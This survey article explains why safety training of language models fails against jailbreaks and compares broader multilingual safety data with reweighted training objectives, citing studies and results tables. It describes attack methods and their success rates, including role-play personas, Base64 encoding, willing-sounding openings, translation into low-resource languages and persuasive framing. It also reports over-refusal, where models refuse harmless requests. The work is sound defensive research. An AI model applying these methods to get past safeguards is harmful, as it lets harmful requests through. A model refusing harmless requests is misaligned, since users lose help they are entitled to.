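# Defending language models against jailbreaks: broader safety training data or a different balance of objectives

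## Why safety training fails, and the two places to change it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The term spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and users began sharing prompts that got around its refusals. Most jailbreaks are text that anyone can type, such as a harmful question placed inside a story or written in a cipher.

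Developers train models against the jailbreaks they know of, but people find new ones. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails for two reasons. Safety examples cover only some of what a model can do, and safety competes with other goals that training rewards. Developers could address the first problem by broadening the safety examples, and the second by giving safety more weight relative to the other goals. These remedies overlap in some cases and differ completely in others, and telling the cases apart requires knowing how chat models are trained.

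### From raw text to refusals

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that might follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany.

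In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. This is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes, but on different text. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to one prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds that earn higher numerical rewards more likely. The reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Pipelines differ, and Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, consider it unsettled whether DPO or RL gives the safer model.

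Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's ordinary chat model, it takes up a small share of SFT and DPO, and the RL data have no safety category. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version after each training stage on two public sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another language model judged whether each answer gave real help with the harmful request.

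| Stage | Training prompts | Of which safety | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5.1%) | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| After RL | 171,950 | none listed | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all of the fall happens at SFT. Later changes on SORRY-Bench amount to ten answers or fewer out of 436, but on AILuminate, with 1,200 requests, the unsafe answers roughly double between SFT and the end of RL. The 3.0% also slightly overstates the effect of a single round of SFT, because Ettinger and colleagues started this run from a sibling model that had already gone through SFT with about 90,000 safety prompts. One plausible reason for the rise at DPO is that many of their preference pairs set a large model's answer against a much smaller model's, and that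 difference in competence has little to do with refusing.

The same release includes models that went straight from pretraining to RL, without SFT. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found that the one trained on general tasks answered 55.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. That increase is roughly what one would expect from rewarding only helpfulness, but the version trained only to follow precise formatting instructions answered 10.3%.

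All these figures are for plainly worded harmful requests. SFT on about a hundred thousand safety prompts evidently handles most of those, at least in a small model. The figures don't cover jailbreaks, which present harmful requests in a different form.

### The two failure modes

Suppose a publisher builds a chatbot to talk about its detective novels and trains it never to reveal the murderer.

Suppose the trainers write all their no-spoiler examples in English, and a reader then asks in Icelandic who the murderer is. The model answers, because it learned Icelandic during pretraining and its general habit of answering questions carries over to that language, while its no-spoiler training included nothing like this request. Wei and colleagues call this failure mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Such inputs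 are bound to exist because pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does (for Olmo 3, trillions of tokens against some 110,000 safety prompts in SFT). The safety training distribution is the range of requests, languages and formats that the safety examples come from, and a jailbreak of this type falls outside it.

Another reader writes in English and asks for a summary of every chapter, including the last, all of equal length. Many of the model's training examples rewarded complete summaries in the requested format, and a smaller number rewarded keeping the murderer's identity secret. No answer satisfies both, and if following the instruction has the stronger influence, the model reveals the murderer. In this kind of failure, called competing objectives, following instructions or continuing text fluently outweighs the safety objective.

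The pressure toward fluency is less obvious than the pressure to follow instructions. A model writes its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the text so far, and in ordinary text a passage that begins by agreeing to a request seldom turns into a refusal. So if an attacker uses a harmless-looking instruction to make the first few words of an answer sound willing, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue. Wei and colleagues see both pressures in many of the jailbreaks that circulated in 2023.

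Both gaps are visible in the published account of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model whose training method shaped GPT-4's. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), over 96% of the training data was English. And when a user asked for something potentially harmful, so that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the team had its labellers put helpfulness first during training. In the final evaluation it had them put harmlessness first, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. It said that training for them would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later.

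Peláez-González and colleagues describe the two failures as regions of the training data. Competing objectives occur where helpful and harmful material overlap, and mismatched generalization occurs in the part of the pretraining data that no preference examples cover. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for places inside the harmful region where safety examples exist but are too sparse to hold up against small changes in wording. This third weakness is worth treating separately, even though it could be seen as a mild case of mismatched generalization, because sparse coverage and missing coverage respond differently to attempts to fix them.

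### What Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found

If the two failures are real, attacks designed around them should work. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 30 types of prompt, including controls, on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used two sets of harmful requests. The curated set had 32 requests, made up of all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weak points, so the developers had already used similar material to inform their safety training. The held-out set had 317 requests, which GPT-4 generated and which were kept only if both GPT-4 and Claude refused them when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data.

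They labelled more than 5,000 outputs by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer to the harmful request, or unclear. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so these rates measure how often refusal failed and may overstate the actual danger.

| Share of the 32 curated requests answered harmfully | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 3% | 0% |
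| Most effective role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 9% |
| Encoding attack | 3% (91% unclear) | 34% | 38% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unchanged request in the top row is one of the study's two controls. It confirms that the models refused these requests when they weren't disguised, so any later success is due to the disguise. The other control is a harmless request put through the same disguises. If a model fails to answer even that, its failure to answer the harmful version isn't evidence of safety, because it may not have understood the request or may be refusing the format. This control matters for two of the results below, but later work on defences often leaves it out.

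Most simple attacks worked on only a minority of requests, but combining several worked much better. The strongest combination got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 94% of the curated requests and from Claude on 81%. On the 317 held-out requests, the researchers ran only their three best attacks, and at least one succeeded on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. One of the three never worked on Claude, so its 99% came from the other two.

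Two further comparisons show that the content of the instructions mattered, not merely their presence. An attack that had GPT-4 open its answer with willing-sounding words succeeded on 22% of requests, and on 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. An attack that ruled out the usual phrases of refusal succeeded on 25%, and on none when the researchers inverted its rules. The encoding result is less clear evidence for mismatched generalization. With only the request encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% harmfully and Claude none. The 34% and 38% came from a version that also changed the form of the answer, which probably adds some of the same effect as a willing opening. The two failures seem to be factors that combine within an attack more than separate types of attack.

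Claude v1.3's handling of role play is the most instructive case for a defender. Anthropic had apparently trained this model to refuse harmful role play, and Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack failed on it, including prompts that worked on GPT-4 more than half the time, though their table shows one persona prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site succeeding on three of 32 requests (9%). But Claude remained vulnerable to encodings, distracting instructions and combinations of attacks, and at least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests. Another drawback was that Claude also refused the harmless control request under the role-play prompts.

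Neither company had published its training data, so the researchers inferred their explanation from the models' outward behaviour, and they call the two failure modes hypotheses. The models are also far behind the current frontier.

### Why a larger model does not help by itself

Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up a model fixes neither failure. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, so a larger model trained on the same objective has the same conflict. Mismatched generalization can get worse, because each new ability lets the model handle a new kind of input that the safety examples may not cover.

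The evidence for the second claim is the table's encoding row, which tests requests written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies 91% of the time and also failed on the harmless control in Base64, so it was safe because it couldn't understand the requests. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, and a third of the requests got through. The role-play row shows the opposite trend, with the best persona prompt succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. Developers had also put more safety work into GPT-4, so neither result isolates the effect of size. The Base64 result does show that a vulnerability can appear together with an ability.

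This leads to the idea of safety-capability parity, which requires safety mechanisms to be able to interpret any text the model can. A filter built on a weaker model that cannot decode Base64 will let through a harmful request written in it. Reward models that score answers during training, and human labellers, will likewise fail to detect harm in text they cannot interpret. Wei and colleagues suggest that parity may be necessary but do not claim it would be enough. They also suggest that settling the conflict of objectives might mean building values in from pretraining onwards. That is a different kind of remedy from fine-tuning, as are separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

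Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles and tried them on commercial models of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23.2% of the requests in their original form by the benchmark's own rather strict judge, 0.8% on average across four simple ciphers, 7.1% across five translations, and 47.9% across five persuasive framings. For GPT-5.5 the corresponding figures were 17.0%, 4.7%, 9.8% and 17.0%. The cipher figures are weak evidence that developers have closed the gap in coverage for well-known formats, because the researchers decoded every reply before judging it. A reply in plain English therefore turned into noise and counted as safe, whatever it contained. A small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 2.5% on the same ciphers and 88.4% on persuasion, probably because it couldn't handle the ciphers. The persuasion figures may mean that developers have only partly resolved the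 conflict of objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes both problems as open, noting that training objectives capture only part of what developers intend and that safeguards can fail in languages that are rare in the training data.

### Training as a weighted sum

The two remedies are easier to compare if one writes the whole of training as a single quantity to make small:

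$$L(\theta) = \sum_k w_k \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model, and each $k$ is one kind of training material, such as web text, helpful answers or safety examples. $D_k$ is the distribution that material comes from, $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is the wanted answer. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model assigns $y$ a low probability. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the distribution, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that average counts. Broadening the safety data changes $D_k$. Changing the balance of objectives changes $w_k$, and therefore how much training rewards safe behaviour relative to helpfulness and to staying close to the earlier model.

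The formula is a useful simplification. Real training pipelines run their stages one after another, so no developer sets all the weights in one place. The number of examples, the number of passes over them and the size of each training step implicitly determine the weights.

If a training set has 90,000 helpful examples and 10,000 safety examples, all weighted equally, safety makes up 10% of the total weight in the training objective. Doubling the weight of every safety example raises that share to 20,000/110,000, or about 18%. Adding a second copy of each safety example without changing the weights gives exactly the same objective, so in this case more data and more weight are equivalent.

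Repeating an example ten times and giving it ten times the weight add the same amount to the total loss, but the two methods are only roughly equivalent during training. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared them in the kind of training neural networks use, where the model is updated after each small batch. Repeating examples worked better than weighting them. Intuitively, an example with ten times the weight changes the model in one large step, while ten copies change it in ten small steps at different times. Their tests covered regression, classification and off-policy prediction, but not language models.

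Weights can also stop having any effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reviews earlier findings that reweighting has little effect on large networks unless something restrains the fit, such as regularization or early stopping. When a network fits every example almost perfectly, its loss on each is near zero, so doubling an example's weight changes almost nothing. How far this applies to chat models depends on how long developers train them. Ettinger and colleagues made two passes over their SFT data, to avoid overfitting, while the InstructGPT team made 16.

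Copying or reweighting safety examples can't make up for kinds of requests that are missing from the data; that takes new data. If all 10,000 safety examples are in English, harmful requests in Icelandic contribute nothing to the training loss, however heavily the examples are weighted. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example: if a heart-failure dataset contains only men, no reweighting can make it represent the general population. Formally, the limit depends on the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs that have any chance of occurring. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that reweighting works when the training support covers the test support. When it doesn't, their extended method handles the uncovered part separately,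 but it needs examples from that part.

That is true of the sum, but a trained network passes all inputs through the same parameters, so learning to refuse in English also changes behaviour in Icelandic, by an amount the formula doesn't give. InstructGPT followed some instructions in other languages even though its data was overwhelmingly English. Most of the case for broader data depends on how far refusals spread beyond their examples, which has to be measured.

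The formula also shows why that case is easy to test badly. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 safety examples in new languages to the mix above and the model becomes safer. The new examples widen the range of $D_k$, but they also raise safety's share of the sum from 10% to 18%, just as duplicating the English examples would. Either change could have made the model safer. A fair test of coverage would keep the number of safety examples fixed and replace some of the English ones with examples in the new languages.

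### The objective in reinforcement learning

In RL the model maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss, and the competition between terms is explicit. The version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right] \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

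The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The next term, the KL penalty, compares the probability that the model in training, $\pi$, gives to the answer with the probability that the SFT model gave it. On average, the penalty grows as the two models drift apart, and it is weighted by $\beta$. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, is higher when the model still predicts pretraining text well. The InstructGPT team added the KL penalty to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and the pretraining term because scores on standard language tests had dropped.

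Some arithmetic shows what the KL penalty does to refusals. Leave out the pretraining term and suppose only two answers to a prompt are possible, refusing and complying. The best policy under this objective then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{comply})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{comply})} \times e^{\,(r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

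Suppose the SFT model refuses a certain disguised request one time in a thousand, and $\beta$ is 0.04. If refusing earns 0.4 more reward than complying, the refusal rate at the optimum rises to about 96%. If it earns only 0.1 more, the rate rises to 1.2%. If the reward model cannot decode the request and scores both answers alike, the rate stays at 0.1%, however long training runs. Parity between the model and its safety mechanisms therefore directly affects the objective, because a reward model that misses the harm leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The objective has no term for prompts that never come up in RL.

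Putting too much weight on a model's old behaviour can make it harder for the model to learn new behaviour. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on the first generation of Alibaba's models, reports that too large a coefficient on the pretraining term considerably impeded alignment with the reward model, while too small a coefficient hardly reduced the loss of general ability. Wei and colleagues cited these same two terms in InstructGPT's objective as grounds for thinking that the trade-off between safety and pretraining is inherent in the method.

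Ettinger and colleagues have since dropped the KL penalty for Olmo 3, calling this common practice, and reported no instability or over-optimization. This removes one explicit objective that competed with safety, but the conflict remains because the network still starts from pretraining and most of the reward still comes from being useful. Dropping the penalty also means that in a run without safety prompts, nothing in the objective preserves the refusals learned in SFT. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the refusals still held up fairly well, with the rate of unsafe answers moving up or down by about a point during RL.

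### Refusing too much

Increasing the weight on safety can make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more jailbreaks, because it can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the worst case, it cannot distinguish the 10,000 safety prompts from the 90,000 helpful ones at all. The refusal probability that minimizes the usual loss is then the weighted share of safety examples, which is 10% with equal weights, 18% if safety examples get double weight, and 50% if they get nine times the weight. The model refuses harmless requests at the same rate as harmful ones. Only something that helps it tell the two apart, such as better examples, can increase refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Real models are far from this worst case on plain requests and closer to it on disguised ones.

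Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Claude v1.3 did this when it refused the harmless control under role play. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as a frequent side effect of existing safety training, with models becoming less helpful on harmless prompts as they get safer against jailbreaks.

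Defences are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every input scores 0%, though it is useless and has no understanding of harm. An evaluation made up only of attacks would therefore rank it at least as high as any useful model. For this reason, some researchers report the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. This program's harm gap is zero because it refuses both kinds of request equally often.

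Training rewards can also favor a model that refuses everything. When Latif and colleagues trained a small reasoning model to be safer, they gave a reward of 0 for refusing a harmless request and 1 for cleanly refusing a harmful one. Their main training set had 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, so a model would average 0.5 by either refusing everything or complying fully with everything, and could only do better by telling the two kinds of prompt apart. For a comparison method, they used a larger set of 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, where refusing everything would average 0.8 under the same reward.

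## Adding languages: safety data in 44 languages

Language is a convenient first test of broader safety data because translation changes the form of a request but not its meaning. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) got past GPT-4's refusals on about 79% of harmful requests by trying several low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, compared with under 1% in English.

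Commercial developers seem to have since dealt with much of this. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on plainly worded harmful requests in English and Korean. The five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, complied 6.0 points more often. Korean is far from the hardest case, though. Some of the caution also looks indiscriminate, because refusals of harmless requests rose in Korean too, in some cases to roughly double the English rate.

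### The gap in open models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured the language gap in open models and then tried to close it with MSafeTemp, a training set in 44 languages. Their main test takes 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and gives each model versions of them in 60 languages. The first three columns below give attack success rates.

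| Model | English, original wording | English, rewritten | Other languages, average | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

An English-only test would rate Olmo as safe as GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, but Olmo answers about one in seven harmful requests when they are translated. Meta's Llama is least safe in English, though part of that comes from wording. The translated requests had all been through a rewriting process, and when the English requests were rewritten the same way, the share Llama answered fell to 8.0%, leaving a gap of under 3 points between English and the other languages.

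Harmful response rates also vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Llama answered 0.4% of the requests harmfully in Dutch and 16.0% in Yoruba. Olmo's rate was 2.4% in French, 24.4% in Greek and 25.8% in Albanian. Qwen3.5-27B shows that an open model can be safe across languages while refusing few harmless requests on this test. GPT-OSS-20B is similarly safe but refuses almost a third of the harmless requests.

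### Building harmful prompts from harmless parts

Asking a good model to translate harmful English prompts into 44 languages tends to fail, because a model with strong safety training refuses to translate them, paraphrase them or adapt them to another culture. When translation does work, the prompts still mention organizations, places and people from the English-speaking world, so they may not resemble anything a local user would ask. Native speakers could write better prompts, but recruiting them for this work is slow and expensive.

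Neuwinger and colleagues separate the wording of a request from the few words that make it harmful. The murderer's identity, which the chatbot must not reveal, can stand in for a real harmful topic. The starting prompt, or seed, might be "Tell me who the murderer is in the last book."

1. Google's Gemma-4-31B replaces the shortest phrase that carries the harm with a labelled blank: "Tell me who the [role] is in the last book." A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, acts as judge and checks that the template makes sense and keeps the rest of the wording.
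2. Gemma translates the words around the blank and leaves the label alone. The judge checks the meaning, the language and the position of the blank. If something is wrong, Gemma repairs only the faulty part, up to three times. It also writes two paraphrases of each template.
3. Gemma fills the blank in the target language. "Killer" produces another forbidden request, and "narrator" produces a harmless one with the same wording. In some prompts it uses a local term instead, which here might mean naming a book that came out only in Icelandic.
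4. The judge checks each finished prompt for harmfulness or harmlessness, fluency, coherence and faithfulness to the template.

For the local terms, Gemma first writes a "cultural card" for each language, listing relevant groups, organizations, events and public figures. It writes out the full sentence around each new term, because pasting words into blanks breaks the grammar in languages with case endings or noun classes. Gemma refuses less because it does not handle the whole harmful request in the new language until the third step.

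Early versions of the judge sometimes reasoned that a prompt was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict, which caused most of the early rejections. The team now asks the judge for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combines the answers in code.

The process produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 seeds in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. Of these seeds, 2,490 were already phrased as jailbreaks. Prompts derived from 2,000 of the seeds were used for training, and those from the other 500 became a second test set. The prompts therefore cover a very wide range of languages and terms, but only the harmful ideas already in the 2,500 English seeds.

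The harmless versions, which are matched benign pairs, were hard to get right. The judge accepted only 52% of the candidates in the training set. Safety professionals who were native or fluent speakers rated samples in 11 languages and endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%, often because a softened or fictional version of a harmful request still seemed harmful to them. Some of what the tests count as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable caution. All the rated languages except Chinese were European, so nobody has checked the labels in languages such as Yoruba or Bengali, where models tend to be weaker.

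Most of the leading models were slightly safer on average when requests used local terms, but those terms also exposed different failures. In one German example, Olmo-3-7B refused all five versions of a harassment request with generic terms, then complied when the request named a real extremist movement and used a local slur. When Neuwinger and colleagues changed only the terms and kept the rest of the wording fixed, generic and local versions succeeded about equally often, but the two sets of successful attacks overlapped by less than half. Local terms seem more useful for widening coverage than for strengthening attacks.

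### What training on the data changed

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on a mixture of safety data and general instructions, then applied DPO. In the mixture for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, refusals of harmful prompts made up 10.5% of the training signal, answers to harmless lookalikes 16.0%, and general instructions 73.5%. The lookalikes include about 25,000 short, harmless commands. Without these, a refusal would have followed nearly every short command in the safety data, and a model could have learned to refuse all short commands.

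The table gives averages across languages on the HarmBench test, plus scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Model and stage | Attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, instruction-tuned | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| after SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
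| after SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Apertus-8B, instruction-tuned | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| after SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

SFT cut attack success by at least 70% in all three models. Its effect on over-refusal varied much more. In Olmo, over-refusal rose tenfold, and the rise came entirely from languages other than English. The English rate stayed at 10.3% after SFT and was 10.1% after DPO, while the Swahili rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1% over the full training.

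Counting every answer that isn't harmful as a refusal gives a rough harm gap for each model. Olmo's was about 76 points at the start, 67 after SFT and 77 after DPO. Over all of training, Llama's rose from 80 to 93 and Apertus's from 79 to 92. On this measure, Llama and Apertus became clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while Olmo mainly became more likely to refuse. Llama's result looks worse on OR-Bench, a separate set of supposedly harmless requests, where its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. However, Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about a fifth of those requests as harmful.

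The loss in mathematics is large, at 7 points for Olmo, 12 for Apertus and almost 16 for Llama. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused it, and some of their other runs support this. When they trained the base model of Apertus v1.5, a newer version, on the safety data alone, its GSM8K score fell only from 67.6% to 66.8%. It fell to 58.0% when they added the general instruction data. But the older Apertus base model lost 5 points from the safety data alone, so the general instruction data doesn't explain all of the loss.

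No reported run uses the same number of safety examples in English only, so the results can't separate the effect of the added languages from the effect of more safety training.

### Why DPO won back some helpfulness

SFT never shows the model an unnecessary refusal marked as the worse of two answers. DPO can, and Neuwinger and colleagues built these comparisons from the fine-tuned model's own answers.

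They sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, and had GPT-OSS-120B label them. A harmful prompt produced a training pair only if its three answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. This seldom happened after SFT, because the model refused most harmful prompts every time. For a harmless prompt, the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected answer was a refusal. If the model hadn't refused on its own, they instructed it to refuse and used the result.

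For Apertus this gave 58,272 pairs, of which 53,184 (91%) came from harmless prompts. The DPO stage therefore mostly trained the model against over-refusal, with a small number of corrections for harmful prompts that still got through. This emphasis is probably the main reason over-refusal fell in all three models. Using the model's own answers should help too, since the natural refusals among them occur exactly where the model misjudges a harmless request. But the team didn't try pairs written by another model or a different share of harmless prompts, so the two effects are hard to separate. In terms of the weighted sum, the SFT stage broadened the data and the DPO stage then shifted the balance back toward helpfulness.

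### How much depends on the judge

A single model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the answers behind nearly all of these results. Neuwinger and colleagues rechecked 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama with judges from a different model family. The new judges agreed closely with the original on over-refusal but only moderately on attack success (Cohen's kappa of 0.40 and 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most of the disagreement arose because the original judge also counts partial compliance as harmful. Attack success fell from the original models to the final ones under every judge. However, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared when the team counted only outright refusals, so many of the answers originally counted as over-refusals were hedged or incomplete.

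The starting level also depends heavily on the judge. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HarmBench requests with a much smaller judge and found no unsafe answers in English, but some in each of five other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues put the same model's rate of unsafe answers in English at 9.9%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes, recommends stress-testing judges by varying the model and the wording and language of its instructions.

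Another concern is that the test prompts come from the same pipeline as the training prompts, though from different seeds. The rate of unsafe answers also fell on AyaRT, a human-annotated multilingual set, from 2.1% to 0.5% for Olmo and from 0.8% to 0.5% for Llama, but there was far less room for improvement. All MSafeTemp prompts are also single messages, so the results don't cover attacks that develop over a conversation.

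### Languages missing from the training data

Sixteen of the 60 languages in the HarmBench test do not appear in the training data, so the results in those languages show how far refusals generalize beyond the training languages.

| Attack success before and after training | 43 trained languages | 16 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
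| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

Safety improved almost as much in the unseen languages as in the trained ones. Some unseen languages have close relatives in the training set, so transfer to them is expected. Bosnian, for example, is close to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque has no known relatives, and Apertus's rate in Basque still fell from 13.7% to 1.7%.

Results were poor in some languages. The attack success rate for Apertus remained at 9.7% in Zulu and 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. For Olmo, the rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, which was in the training data, possibly because Olmo could hardly write Amharic at first and training improved its Amharic faster than its refusals. This would repeat what happened with GPT-4 and Base64. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, notes that models also follow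 instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, so a low attack success rate there is weak evidence of safety.

The ability to answer harmless requests may transfer to unseen languages less well than refusal does. Llama's over-refusal rate across the 16 unseen languages rose from about 4% to 7%, and it reached 13.3% in both Welsh and Urdu.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) directly compared English-only and multilingual training in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues then used DPO to restore refusals with RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages.

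After English-only training, attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 5.1% of the time on average and 19.8% of the time in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages lowered the average to 0.5%, but the multilingual set also had 12 times as many examples, so the improvement may not be due to language coverage alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was lower with English-only training (2.5%) than with all 12 languages (3.5%).

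The smaller model also allows a fairer test, because Krasnodębska and colleagues trained it on each language separately with the same number of examples. In seven of the 11 other languages, training in English gave a lower attack success rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 6.2% after training in English and 8.1% after training in Latvian. Training in other languages transferred poorly to English, and the model trained only on Latvian answered 35% of the harmful requests in English. However, the model trained only on English often stopped replying in the user's language, and the rate at which it did so fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

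These experiments may overstate how easily refusals spread. The models had been through Meta's safety training before someone disabled their refusals, so the English examples could be restoring behaviour they had learned before. Also, every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, and Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public RefusEU model on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages, and found an average attack success rate of 0.0% outside English, the same score a model that refused everything would get.

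*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also finds that safety training transfers only partly from well-resourced languages. Training only on those languages left Qwen3-8B with 23.4% attack success on MultiJail, and adding other languages consistently gave better results. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry inside the model. A refusal direction taken from a language where the model refuses reliably also controls refusals in other languages, but one taken from a language with very weak refusals does not reliably affect any of them.

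The same work discusses a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that models represent refusal in much the same way across languages but separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English. If this is right, it would explain why a modest amount of training raises refusals in almost every language, and why it also makes a model like Olmo refuse more harmless requests.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to transfer that recognition from English. For each harmful request $x$ they calculate how strongly the model prefers a safe answer $y_s$ to an unsafe one $y_u$:

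$$g(x) = \frac{\log \pi(y_s \mid x)}{|y_s|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_u \mid x)}{|y_u|}$$

Dividing by each answer's length stops long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average preference was 1.58 in English, where 9% of attacks succeeded, and 0.04 in Bengali, where 55% did. The method trains the model until its preference in the other language matches, up to a scaling factor, its original preference on the same request in English. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representation of the English text from changing much.

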